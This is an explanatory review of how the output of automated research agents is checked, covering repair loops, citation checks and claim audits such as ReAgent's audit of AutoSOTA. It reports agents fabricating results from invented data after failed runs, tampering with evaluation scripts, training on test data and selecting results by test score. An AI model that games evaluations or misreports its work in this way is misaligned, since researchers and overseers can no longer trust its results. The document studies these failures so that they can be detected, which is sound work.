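# Checking the output of automated research agents by running code, verifying citations and auditing claims

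## How research agents work and what can be checked

A research agent is software that uses large language models to carry out several stages of research, such as searching the literature, writing code, running experiments and drafting a paper about the results. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) also include systems that carry out only one stage, as long as the system rather than a person chooses the next action. Most research agents work on machine learning, where an experiment is a program and the whole project can run on a computer. This makes their output easier to check than most science, at least in principle, because a project leaves behind code, data, logs, result files and a bibliography that someone can use to compare what the paper states with what happened.

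Research agents can produce a large volume of work that needs checking. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions one system, FARS, that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, or roughly one every 2.3 hours. Human referees do not work at that pace, so programs and other language models do much of the checking.

### From a question to a paper

The best-documented research agent is the AI Scientist. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from the company Sakana AI and several universities, presented it as the first system to go from an idea to a finished machine-learning manuscript on its own, for less than $15 a paper. It needed a person to supply a template, a small working program that it then modified. A second version wrote its code from scratch. In 2025 the developers submitted three of the second version's papers, with the organisers' permission,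 to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. One scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. The full account, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Nature* in March.

The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and people had chosen the three papers from a larger output, partly by checking that the code ran without errors and correctly implemented the idea. So the best-known success of a research agent already involved a human check of the code. Sakana AI lists inaccurate citations among the system's remaining faults. Each paper also took more money and time than before, around $140 and up to 15 hours, as one developer estimated in Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready*.

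The system starts from a broad topic. A language model proposes ideas and stores each as a record with a title, a hypothesis, an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interest, novelty and feasibility. The system then searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and discards ideas that are too similar to existing work.

The model then writes a script for the experiments, and the system runs it immediately, ideally in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files, network and computing power. If the script crashes, the error trace can go back to the model for another attempt (a repair loop). If it runs successfully, it saves metrics such as losses and accuracies to files. The system plots these metrics, and a model that can read images checks the plots for missing legends or misleading axes. The newer version builds a tree of such attempts and stores the script,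 plan, any error trace, running time and metrics for each one, along with a label, "buggy" or "non-buggy". It can also repeat an experiment with different random seeds, the starting values for a program's random number generator, and compute the mean and spread of the results.

For the write-up, a model turns the notes and plots into a LaTeX manuscript. The system searches Semantic Scholar again, for up to 20 rounds, and writes a short justification for each work it cites. This stage produces the text, the bibliography and the finished PDF, which an automated reviewer then scores. Kong and colleagues count eight stages in the full life of a paper, including rebuttals and slides, and warn that errors from an early stage can grow in later ones.

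### Six questions about one sentence

Suppose a research agent writes a paper containing the sentence "Our method reaches 87.3% accuracy, five points above Smith et al." "Our method" refers to a script, 87.3 should come from a metrics file, Smith et al. should come from the literature search, and "five points above" should come from the model that wrote the text. A checker can ask whether the code ran, whether 87.3 appears in a log, whether a new run gives the same number, whether the code implements the method described in the paper, whether Smith et al. exists and reports 82.3%, and whether the comparison justifies the conclusion. Each question needs its own check, because a yes to one does not answer the next.

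An execution check runs the code and records whether it finishes and what it outputs. A script can finish and log 83.7%, and the model can still swap two digits when it writes the results section. In an independent test of the first AI Scientist, five of twelve experiments failed to execute, according to *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (2026). The other seven led to manuscripts, and *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025), the original report of the test, found incorrect or hallucinated numbers in four of them. Lu and colleagues, who built the system, had seen an early version invent an entire table of ablations (experiments that remove one component at a time) when the prompt asked for ablations it had never run.

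A reported result of 87.3% may match the log and still not be reproducible. It may have come from one lucky seed, with the next run giving 84.9%, or the dataset may no longer be available for another run. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 repositories written by research agents, and only 33 reproduced their reported numbers. Many of the failures had practical causes, such as missing data or broken evaluation scripts, so a failed rerun is weak evidence that the original number was wrong.

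Code that reruns successfully may still not implement the procedure the paper describes, a problem called a method-code mismatch. Eight of those 33 repositories had one. In the crudest case, the script prints "87.3" every time without computing it. More often, the program computes something real that differs from the description. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a paper whose stated method uses MadGraph and Pythia, two programs that simulate particle collisions, but whose code fits a toy formula to labels it generated itself. Lu and colleagues found a subtler case in a paper they had picked to showcase the first AI Scientist. The main numbers matched the logs exactly, but the method relied on a layer that enlarged its input, and the code used only the first two dimensions of that layer's output, so the input was not effectively enlarged.

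Next, let the code do what the paper describes. Smith et al. may still not exist. An existence check tests whether a cited work is real and its bibliographic details are right; a support check tests whether the work says what the citing sentence attributes to it. If Smith et al. is a real paper but reports 85.3%, the five points shrink to two, and no amount of rerunning the agent's own code will reveal it. *ScientistOne* (2026), which compares its own system with others, shows how far code and references can come apart. One rival produced 12 papers out of 15 that matched their code, yet 21 of its 222 references were invented. The second AI Scientist had no invented references among 159, and only 5 papers of 15 that matched. (Part of that low figure comes from extra tuning code in the files, which the judges counted as a mismatch.)

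Even if the 87.3% is real and reproducible, the method is the one described in the text, and Smith et al. does report 82.3%, the new method may not be better. The agent's model might have twice as many parameters. Lu and colleagues conceded in 2024 that their system had trouble running comparisons that control for model size or computing time. The agent may also have tried many variants and kept the one with the best test score, which defeats the purpose of a test set because the winning score is then partly luck.

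Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested for that second problem in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*. They gave the selection step of two research agents five candidate experiments, ranked by their training and validation results, and then reversed the test scores so that the best candidate had the worst one. The second AI Scientist picked the top candidate in 82% of trials before the reversal and 31.5% after it. It had never picked the bottom candidate before the reversal, but did so in 49% of trials afterwards. Both agents also sometimes evaluated on a subset of the data, or on data they had made up, without saying so in their papers. In three runs, the second AI Scientist reported 100% accuracy on test labels even though Luo and colleagues had falsified 20% or 30% of them.

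Sometimes a paper's conclusion contradicts its own numbers. The showcase paper from 2024 reported a "3.3% improvement (from 0.090 to 0.093)" on a measure where lower is better. A program that only checks whether numbers match the logs would pass both figures. A repository can also agree with its paper in every detail when the experiment is badly designed. Shen and colleagues state that their tool does not judge scientific validity.

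### During production or afterwards

Some checks happen while the agent is still working and can change the paper, as when the agent rewrites code after an error trace or redraws a plot after a complaint. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a check of this kind in *VeriLoop*, which blocks the release of a report and identifies the file and line at fault. However, anything the system measures while producing a paper can influence what it produces. In the selection experiment, test accuracy influenced which experiment went into the paper, although it should have been only a final measurement.

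An audit of a finished paper produces a verdict, often one for each claim, but does not correct the paper. In a claim audit, the auditor compares individual statements with the code, logs and sources. If these artifacts contradict a reported method or result, the auditor labels the claim a fabrication, whether or not anyone intended to deceive. If they are too incomplete to confirm or refute the claim, the auditor labels it unverifiable.

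That last verdict is common. Shen and colleagues had to set aside 92 of 188 repositories, mostly because a dataset or a trained model was unavailable. Ding and colleagues found that 83% of 24 systems release their code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. For many systems, then, an outsider can read the code that might have produced the 87.3% but has no record showing whether it did.

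### Rules, models that read the files, and models that read the paper

Fixed rules take the least compute of any checker. They are ordinary programs that give the same answer every time. One rule in VeriLoop collects the decimals in the logs and flags longer decimals in the report that match none of them, allowing for rounding and changes of unit. The rule can't detect a wrong calculation if the agent copied its result correctly. Yang and colleagues had a script that divided the errors of separate segments of the data by the size of the whole dataset. The script ran without an error message, but every accuracy figure that depended on it was wrong.

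A checker can notice that only if it understands what the script is for. A language model that inspects the artifacts can do so, though it costs more and can itself be mistaken. Text-only review requires much less of the model, which reads the paper but doesn't inspect or run the code. The AI Scientist's automated reviewer, for example, reads the PDF, writes five reviews and merges them into a decision. On ICLR papers from 2025, its balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on accepted and on rejected papers) was 66%, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. But this figure measures agreement with acceptance decisions, and referees usually recommend acceptance without opening the logs. *FARS* (2026), which describes the system with the 100 papers, states that automated reviewers in general were not built to detect nonexistent citations or methods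 that differ from the code.

Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model detects methodological flaws better when it has a project's logs and code as well as the paper. They tested four kinds of flaw, with 200 examples of each kind, half of them flawed. With the paper alone, the model was right 51% of the time, which is about chance. It caught 47% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 44% of the sound ones. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time, caught 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* gives later accuracy figures from the same group, 53.7% without the logs and code and 81.5% with them. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the researchers planted some of the flaws by hand, and planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. But the logs and code do seem to help, since several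 of these flaws leave no trace in the paper's text. Someone still needs to check the model's verdicts, given how many sound projects it wrongly flagged.

### Counting a checker's mistakes

A single accuracy figure hides which way a checker errs. Yang and colleagues ran their fixed rules on 16 small research projects, seven of them faulty, with this outcome:

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
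| Flagged | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Passed | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 7 | 9 | 16 |

Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, here 5 of 7, or 71%. Recall, also called the detection rate, is the share of faulty items that the checker flags. It is also 5 of 7 here, but only because the number of flagged projects happens to equal the number of faulty ones. The false-positive rate is the share of sound items that the checker flags, 2 of 9, or 22%. Prevalence is the share of all items that are faulty, 7 of 16, or 44%.

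These figures come from the developers, who finished the rules after seeing these 16 projects. The figures are also very uncertain because there are so few cases, with a 95% interval for recall of 36% to 92%.

Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the checker. Writing *r* for recall, *f* for the false-positive rate and *p* for prevalence,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the same rules, with the same recall and false-positive rate, were applied to 1,000 projects of which only 10 were faulty, they would catch about 7 and wrongly flag about 220 of the 990 sound ones. Precision would drop from 71% to 3%. Citation screening has this problem because invented references can be very rare. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors* (2026) first put their share in a set of survey papers at 17%, then at about 0.14% after correcting its checker's errors.

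## Running and repairing generated code

The easiest thing to check about the 87.3% is whether the code ran, and most research agents check this while they are still working. A crash leads to a repair, so an execution check changes the code as well as filtering it, and some of the changes make it worse.

### One repair loop in detail

*MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes Munin, an open-source research assistant that a laboratory can run on its own computers. Munin mostly answers questions using a group's collection of papers, but it also writes code for calculations and plots. The paper reports tests of the question answering only, not how often the code stage works, but the rules for that stage are explicit enough to follow step by step.

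Munin checks each script according to its programming language. It runs Python in a sandbox, compiles C++ without running it, and only parses R and passes it through a linter, a program that looks for suspicious patterns in code. Munin labels each script "executed", "compiled" or "linted" so that users don't mistake an R script that has never run for a tested one. The model does not choose the check. Fischer and colleagues reason that a model deciding whether its own code needs a test run has an incentive to say no, since that takes less work.

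The sandbox is active from the first import because importing a Python module runs its top-level code. If isolation began only with the test run, a bad module could already have deleted files. Inside the sandbox, the script has a fixed set of scientific packages and can't install others. It has no network access, can write only to a single scratch directory, and runs under limits on memory, processes and time. Munin also limits the script's threads and share of the processor, so an operator can restrict the code stage to one or two cores when the language model needs the machine, instead of switching it off.

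If a Python script fails, the repair loop starts. Fischer and colleagues describe it in prose, and as pseudocode it looks roughly like this:

```
run the script in the sandbox
seen = empty set
repairs = 0

while the script fails:
    signature = hash(exception type, final stack frame)
    if signature is in seen, or repairs = 3:
        stop and report the failure
    add signature to seen
    have the model edit the script, given the error
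    repairs = repairs + 1
    run the script in the sandbox

label the script "executed"
```

The final stack frame is the place in the code where the error was raised, which is often deep inside a library. If the same type of error occurs again at the same place, Munin treats the model as stuck and stops, even if repair attempts remain.

Suppose a user wants a decay curve fitted to a file of measurements, and the model's script imports a curve-fitting package that the sandbox lacks. The first run fails with a ModuleNotFoundError on the import line. That error signature is new, so the model gets the error and rewrites the fit with SciPy, which the sandbox has. The second run fails with a ValueError from inside NumPy because the signal column has missing values. This signature is new too, and the model fills the gaps with zeros. The third run fails with the same ValueError from the same line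 of NumPy, this time because the time column has missing values. Munin now stops after two repairs, even though the second one fixed the signal column. The signature records only the type of error and where it surfaced, so it is the same for both columns.

A looser rule would waste more runs on models that really are stuck, so this drawback may be acceptable. The example would have ended worse if the time column had been complete, because the third run would have finished and Munin would have returned a script labelled "executed" with a curve that the invented zeros had pulled down. Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that execution only shows that a script runs without error, and they leave the final check of the result to the user. Munin returns the figure with the script and its data partly because a person may spot an inverted trend in a plot but is unlikely to spot a wrong number in a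 sentence.

Munin also excludes model-written tests from the loop, because an agent that writes its own tests can weaken them to pass. The tests come from the specification or a separate step instead.

### Giving up on a script, or on the idea

In Munin, a stuck script ends the attempt. The second AI Scientist works on many scripts at once, so a crash stops only one branch. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) explain in *The AI Scientist-v2* that each time the system chooses scripts from its tree to develop further, it picks one labelled "buggy" with a preset probability and has the model use the stored error to write a corrected version. Otherwise, a model picks the most promising working script and the system tries to improve it. Up to four of these jobs run in parallel by default, according to the blog codepointer's walkthrough of the source code, *Inside the Autonomous AI Scientist Featured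 in Nature*.

The stopping rules here apply to whole stages of the project. The first stage ends once a basic prototype runs. The second, which tunes settings such as the learning rate, ends once the training curves level off and the code has run on at least two datasets. The main experiments and the ablations continue until the computing budget runs out. If the main experiments finish much faster than planned, the system suggests more complex ones. "Buggy" can mean that a plot has an unclear axis label as well as that the code crashed.

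*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) first checks the code for obvious defects without running it, such as metrics typed in as constants or two ablations with identical code. It then runs the experiment in a container. The container has network access while it installs packages and downloads data, but not during the experiment, so the script can't fetch ready-made results. If the experiment fails, the model writes a fix and the system runs it again, until the experiment works or the repair budget runs out.

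Once an experiment has run, the outer loop has three instances of a model discuss the results as an optimist, a sceptic and a methodologist. The system then moves on to the paper, refines the experiment or goes back to choose a new hypothesis. It can make up to ten refinements and two changes of direction. Unlike Munin's loop, which ends at the first clean run, this one can continue after a clean run if the results are useless.

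### What repair gains

Liu and colleagues measured the effect of repair by running the system with and without it. Both versions worked on the same ten machine-learning topics without human help and had three attempts at each. A topic counted as complete if at least one attempt led to a manuscript. The system completed all ten topics with repair and six without it. Ten topics is a small sample. If repair made no difference, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that the four topics with different results all favoured the same version.

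The completed manuscripts also had a lower average quality score without repair, 4.83 out of 10 against 5.62 with repair, and one of six reached the acceptance mark, compared with three of ten. Liu and colleagues point out that the topics that survive without repair tend to be easier. The true loss of quality may therefore be larger than the difference in scores.

Their comparison with other systems is weaker evidence about repair. On 25 topics, with the same underlying model, AutoResearchClaw working alone failed to produce valid results on two, and the second AI Scientist failed on six. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the second AI Scientist's lack of recovery, and list it among the systems that abort when execution fails. But Yamada and colleagues say its search deliberately returns to failed scripts. The two systems also differ in many other respects, any of which could explain the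 four extra failures.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much shorter loop. A model turns a written idea into a change to an existing program, writing ten versions in parallel. If a version can't be applied to the program's files, the model gets the log and can revise it up to twice. The system takes the first version that can be applied and runs the actual experiment with it on a GPU. If the experiment crashes, the system doesn't attempt any further repair.

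Claude Sonnet 4.5 got valid results for 84% of its own 50 ideas on one task and 90% of its 50 on another. When GPT-5 implemented Claude's ideas instead, the rates fell to 42% and 78%. A failed run can therefore reflect the model that wrote the code as much as the idea, though these figures don't isolate what the revisions contributed.

### Finished but wrong

A completion rate counts runs that finish, even if their results are meaningless. For example, one of Liu and colleagues' ten topics was a comparison of cross-validation strategies, which estimate a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding out part of the data. The system planned eight strategies and the code ran, but every strategy came out with a bias of exactly zero and no variance.

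A built-in check flagged the identical conditions, but only as a warning, and the run continued to a complete manuscript. A later check compared the paper's numbers with the logs and passed them because the logs contained the same zeros. The paper scored 4 out of 10. In another run, the system received scripted guidance that stood in for a human expert, including a request to verify that the strategies gave different results. This time they did, and that paper scored 8.

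The second AI Scientist's accepted workshop paper had a less visible fault. When Yamada and colleagues examined its code, they found that about 57% of the data overlapped between the training and test sets. A network can do well on such a test partly by remembering the answers, so the overlap could significantly affect the results. It causes no error message, and neither of the two published reviews mentions it. (The paper reported a negative result, so the overlap did not at least produce a false success.)

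### When removing the error makes things worse

Repair can also add faults of its own, because the loop accepts any edit that makes the error go away. Suppose a script tries to download a dataset of product reviews and fails because the sandbox has no network. The model might "fix" it like this:

```
try:
    data = load_dataset("reviews")
except Exception:
    data = make_random_reviews(1000)
```

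The script now finishes, having trained a real classifier on invented reviews and logged the accuracy it measured. The number in the paper will match the log, and a second run will reproduce it if the random seed is fixed. A search for hard-coded metrics will also find nothing, because the script computes its accuracy. The model could also suppress the exception and skip every seed that crashes, so that the average covers only the runs that worked. It could even return a constant in place of a metric that won't compute, which is the crudest of these edits and the easiest for a program to find.

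In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) gave ten research proposals to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which at the time ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of the ten projects, the agent based its reported results on synthetic or placeholder data it had invented.

The execution logs suggest why. When the agent hit an error or could not get a package to work, it would generate plausible results instead of reporting that the experiment had failed, even when it had been explicitly told not to fabricate. In one project, a human reviewer noticed unrealistic R² scores (the share of variation in the data that a model explains), and the logs showed that the agent had failed to run the experiment and had simulated the results.

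Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the paper alone. One objected that random sampling should score close to 0.5, but the paper reported 0.65. Chen and colleagues' language-model judges, which could also read the code and logs, found more cases.

The figure of eight in ten is not a good estimate for current agents, because it comes from ten projects, one agent and a model from early 2025, and the count relies on the language-model judges. The explanation that the agent prioritizes complete-looking output over correct output is a hypothesis, as Chen and colleagues say. But the risk is not specific to that model, because any loop that treats a clean exit as success will accept invented data as readily as a real fix.

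Sandboxes may add to the problem, because they cause some of the errors that a model then has to get rid of. Liu and colleagues ran their system 70 times with varying amounts of scripted guidance, and 13 runs produced no valid paper. Eleven of these ended just before the draft, where the system is designed to stop if the experiments have produced no usable metric. The causes included missing packages and datasets that would not load in the sandbox. Similar problems preceded the invented results in *MLR-Bench*, but in these 11 runs the system stopped without writing a false paper.

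A stop like this lowers the completion rate, so a high completion rate can be a bad sign. When Liu and colleagues removed their check of the paper's numbers against the logs, the share of manuscripts that reached the acceptance mark rose from three in ten to five in ten, but three of those five contained values that weren't in any measurement record.

Since instructions alone did not prevent fabrication, some developers restrict the model's direct access to data. In Munin, data from a document reaches the script only as a reference to a stored file, so the model has no values to retype. According to codepointer, the model that draws the second AI Scientist's final plots likewise gets the locations of the result files but not the raw numbers, which its script has to load. Both measures protect real results from being miscopied, but they don't help if an earlier script filled the file with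 invented data.

### Letting results choose the next idea

Si and colleagues also used execution results to decide which ideas to try next. They gave the model two tasks. The first was to find a better way to train a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to solve mathematics problems, starting from GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The second was to shorten the time an even smaller model needs to reach a given level of prediction error.

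In each round, the model proposed 50 ideas for the first task or 80 for the second, and the system ran them all. After the first round, some new ideas had to combine earlier ones that had beaten the baseline, and the rest had to differ from what the model had already tried. The share of combinations grew each round.

Within ten rounds, accuracy on the mathematics task rose from 48.0% to 69.4%. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment had reached 68.8%. Training time on the other task fell from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1. The 69.4% is probably somewhat inflated, because it is the highest validation accuracy that the best of many ideas reached at any point in training.

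A large number of attempts will turn up some good ideas even without feedback, so Si and colleagues compared the search with independent sampling. For the training-time task, they drew 80, 160 and 240 ideas from GPT-5 and compared the best of each set with the first three rounds of the search. The two methods were about level in the first round, and the search was clearly ahead from the second round on. This suggests that the results of earlier runs made later ideas better, at least for this model and task. Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better solutions over more rounds, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 levelled off early.

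A search guided by a score can arrive at solutions that cheat. During early development, models several times changed the network so that it could look ahead at the words it was supposed to predict. Such a program runs without error and scores very well. Si and colleagues responded by freezing the evaluation settings and having the network predict one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time in the final test. For the mathematics task, they moved the validation code to a separate file that the system could neither read nor change. AutoResearchClaw similarly uses a read-only module to report the metrics.

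Si and colleagues then trained a model, Qwen3-30B, to propose better ideas, using the execution results as its reward. The average idea improved but the best one did not, and for research the best one matters more. The model's reasoning became shorter, and it settled on a few simple ideas that were easy to implement. Code for such ideas rarely crashes, so the training may have rewarded the model partly for proposing ideas whose code would run.

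## ReAgent: reproduced numbers from code that does something else

Shen and colleagues built their auditing tool, ReAgent, with one stage that reads the code and one that runs it, because a rerun alone can't show whether the code implements the described method.

### From a claim to a verdict

ReAgent first extracts the claims from a paper and turns each into a structured record, called a claim contract. For the 87.3%, the record might look like this:

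```
claim type:  experimental result
component:   the proposed method
dataset:     the test set named in the paper
metric:      accuracy
settings:    learning rate 0.001, 50 epochs
reported:    87.3
location:    results section, first table
```

ReAgent then looks for the code behind each record. It starts with the README, the configuration files and the scripts that launch the experiments, then moves to the code that implements the method and computes the metric. After ReAgent links the claims to code, a language model called the Review Agent looks for missing components, settings that differ from the paper and broken dependencies. If a claim can only be checked by running the code, ReAgent notes what the run needs, what it should output and what evidence to keep.

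In the second stage, the Review Agent plans the run and another model, the Reproduce Agent, carries it out. The Reproduce Agent installs software, downloads data where it can and launches the experiment. It may correct a file path or an environment setting, but it may not change the method. Without that rule, repeated repairs could rewrite the experiment, and ReAgent would be auditing its own code. After each round, the Review Agent decides whether the evidence is sufficient. If it isn't, the Review Agent plans another attempt, unless the budget has run out.

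Each experimental claim gets one of four verdicts. Matched means the run supports the reported result, and Mismatched means the run contradicts it. Blocked means missing or unusable files prevented a proper test. Not Reproduced presumably covers attempts that end without a usable result for some other reason.

### The AutoSOTA audit

Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on repositories from a single research agent, *AutoSOTA*, which Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) presented a few months earlier. AutoSOTA takes a published machine-learning paper with public code, gets the code to run, and edits it over many rounds to beat the original score. It repeats the evaluation after each edit and keeps the best version.

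In early experiments, Li and colleagues saw the agent tamper with the test to raise its score more often than they had expected. They responded with a list of prohibited actions, including changing the evaluation script, hard-coding predictions and training on test data. The agent has to check its ideas against this list before trying them. Even so, they attribute 20 failures among 125 papers to violations that the supervision did not prevent.

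AutoSOTA's developers released 188 repositories. Shen and colleagues set aside 92 of them as unverifiable because 79 lacked a dataset or trained model, ten had no source code and three had no report. Three Claude models flagged possible inconsistencies in the other 96, and three of the researchers checked each flag against the code. They also inspected the repositories where the models had found none.

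They found at least one static inconsistency, meaning one that is visible without running the code, in 28 of the 96. In ten repositories, the code did something substantially different from the description. Seven exposed test data or labels during training, tuning or the choice of a random seed, even though AutoSOTA's rules forbid the use of test data in training. Four reported settings that the code did not use, four left out a component they described, and one had hard-coded results. (The seven categories that Shen and colleagues defined in advance account for only 27 findings, so at least one of the 28 repositories must have counted as inconsistent for some other reason, such as a missing dependency or an exposed credential.)

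Some of these faults may come from the human-written code that AutoSOTA started with. Shen and colleagues did not audit human projects in the same way, so their figures can't show whether agents are more prone to these faults than people.

None of the 96 repositories used an invented dataset, unlike most of the projects in *MLR-Bench*. AutoSOTA's task is easier because it starts with a working program and real data. The audit had also excluded repositories with missing data beforehand.

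Eight of the 33 repositories that reproduced their numbers had a static inconsistency, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | No static inconsistency | Static inconsistency | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Numbers reproduced | 25 | 8 | 33 |
| Numbers not reproduced | 43 | 20 | 63 |
| Total | 68 | 28 | 96 |

24% of the repositories with reproducible numbers were inconsistent, compared with 32% of the others. With so few cases, this difference could easily be chance. In this sample, a successful rerun was at best weak evidence that the code did what the paper described. A tool that only reran experiments would have passed all eight inconsistent repositories in the top row, but ReAgent's static stage caught seven of them.

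### A propensity score that was not there

One repository reported a better way to estimate the effect of a treatment. Its benchmark, IHDP, combines real data about infants with simulated outcomes, so researchers know the true effect for each child. The usual measure of error is PEHE,

PEHE = √( (1/*n*) Σ (τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ)² ),

where τᵢ is the true effect for child *i*, τ̂ᵢ is the estimate and *n* is the number of children. According to the agent's report, adding a propensity feature and combining several models reduced PEHE from 0.1829 to 0.1539.

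A propensity score is the probability that someone with given characteristics *x* receives the treatment, *e*(*x*) = P(*T* = 1 | *X* = *x*). To use it as a feature, a researcher estimates it from records of who received the treatment and gives it to the main model as an extra input. ReAgent found that the evaluation code instead used an S-learner, a single model μ(*x*, *t*) that predicts the outcome from the characteristics and the treatment. The estimated effect is the model's prediction with treatment minus its prediction without, μ(*x*, 1) − μ(*x*, 0).

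The propensity score depends on who received the treatment and doesn't use the outcomes, which the S-learner learns from. A reader of the report would conclude that modelling who gets treated improves the estimates, but the experiment never tested that. The code still runs and outputs a PEHE, and a figure of 0.1539 doesn't show which technique produced it.

The improvement is 15.86%, exactly the gain that Li and colleagues list for *CausalPFN*, a 2025 paper about a transformer that learns from simulated data to estimate causal effects in new datasets. So the repository is probably AutoSOTA's modification of that model. If so, one of the 105 improvements that Li and colleagues count as successes came from a different technique than the one its report names.

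### A web page in place of a model

In another repository, the reported peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was 32.24 decibels. PSNR measures how closely an image matches a reference, and higher is better. ReAgent's static stage found that the code agreed with the description, but when ReAgent ran the evaluation, it got 30.66 decibels. The gap of 1.58 decibels corresponds to a mean squared error about 44% larger, so the agent appeared to have exaggerated its result.

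However, the evaluation was only the last step of a longer pipeline, and the earlier part had failed. That part needed a file of trained weights, but the file with the right name contained an HTML page. (This can happen when a download link leads to an error page and a script saves it without checking the contents.) ReAgent returned Blocked instead of Mismatched, which seems right, because the 30.66 did not come from the full procedure in the report and so neither confirms nor refutes the 32.24.

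An auditor can also cause a failure by taking a shortcut. A third repository reported that its AUROC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, had risen from 99.31 to 99.42 over twelve rounds of edits. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, ran a simplified version to save computing time and wrongly concluded that nobody could verify the improvement. ReAgent ran the official evaluation and got 99.42. (A gain of 0.11 points after twelve rounds could still be partly luck, even if it comes out the same every time.)

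### How often ReAgent is wrong

Shen and colleagues compared ReAgent with Codex and Static-Audit. Codex got the same papers, repositories and computing environment as ReAgent. Shen's team adapted Static-Audit from the method Luo and colleagues used to detect flaws from logs and code. All three tools used GPT-5.4. In the table, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and the last column is the share of repositories for which a tool got both the static and the dynamic decision right.

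| | Static accuracy | Static recall | Static F1 | Experiments completed | Dynamic accuracy | Both right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAgent | 78.1% | 82.1% | 68.7% | 76.0% | 90.6% | 70.8% |
| Codex | 41.7% | 67.9% | 40.4% | 60.4% | 79.2% | 35.4% |
| Static-Audit | 31.3% | 100% | 45.9% | – | – | – |

The published figures don't include false flags, but it's possible to calculate them. There were 28 inconsistent repositories, so ReAgent's recall of 82.1% means that it caught 23 and missed five. Its accuracy of 78.1% means 75 correct decisions out of 96. Subtracting the 23 leaves 52 sound repositories that it correctly passed. There were 68 sound ones in total, so it wrongly flagged 16. The same calculation for the other tools, plus an imaginary checker that calls every repository consistent, gives these counts:

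| | Correct flags | False flags | Missed | Static accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 5 | 78.1% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 9 | 41.7% |
| Static-Audit | 28 | 66 | 0 | 31.3% |
| Calling everything consistent | 0 | 0 | 28 | 70.8% |

ReAgent classifies only seven more repositories correctly than the imaginary checker, but it is much more useful for finding faults because the imaginary checker never flags anything. A person who followed up ReAgent's 39 flags would find 23 of the 28 inconsistent repositories without reading all 96. However, 41% of those flags would be false alarms, so someone would still have to check the code before treating a flag as a finding.

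Codex did no better than chance on the static task. It flagged 68% of the inconsistent repositories and 69% of the sound ones. Static-Audit caught every inconsistent repository because it flagged 94 of the 96 repositories. Luo and colleagues designed the original method for a different set of flaws, so this is not a fair test of it. The scoring also penalizes tools that make many separate judgments, because one flag marks the whole repository. If a checker examined 20 claims in a sound repository and had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each one, it would flag the repository 64% of the time.

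The dynamic stage performed better. If the 33 reproduced repositories are the correct positives, a checker that always answered "not supported" would be right 65.6% of the time, compared with 90.6% for ReAgent. But that score combines Mismatched, Blocked and Not Reproduced into one answer, so it doesn't measure how reliably ReAgent distinguishes an exaggerated result from a missing file, which was the difficulty in the PSNR case.

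ReAgent completed an experiment in 73 repositories but reproduced the reported numbers in only 33, so at least 40 completed runs did not give the reported result. In some of these repositories, ReAgent may have been able to run only part of the pipeline, as in the PSNR case.

### Thirty reproductions that mostly ran

Code can also run without testing the claim when an agent tries to reproduce a well-known paper. In *Beyond Execution*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had their system, ABE-Ralph, attempt 30 such reproductions in 12 areas of machine learning. A contract fixes the datasets, baselines, metrics and essential components before ABE-Ralph writes any code, and it also limits repairs. If the program runs out of memory, for example, ABE-Ralph may process fewer images at a time but may not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

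Yu and colleagues report a "robust execution rate" of 93%, which would be 28 of the 30 runs, although they don't define the term. Only 13 runs passed all their checks. The other 17 had at least one of five kinds of failure:

| Failure | Runs | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | An image-segmentation run left out important biomedical datasets |
| Unreported change to the protocol | 6 | A retrieval model trained without the difficult negative examples it depends on |
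| Essential method or comparison missing | 5 | A test of whether one image generator is faster than another never ran the slower one |
| Conclusion reversed at small scale | 4 | A vision transformer lost to older networks without its usual pretraining |
| Wrong names in the results file | 2 | The file used "acc" instead of "accuracy" |

If 28 of the 30 runs executed and 17 had a failure, at least 15 executed and still had a failure. Counting all 17 is a little harsh, because a wrong name in a results file is not a scientific error and an incomplete run may include an accurate account of what is missing. Excluding the runs that had only those problems leaves 12 of 30 with a failure.

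One of the 12 was a reproduction of PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. All nine experiments with simulated robots crashed. The report still claimed success at continuous control, based on CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task with only two discrete actions, left and right.

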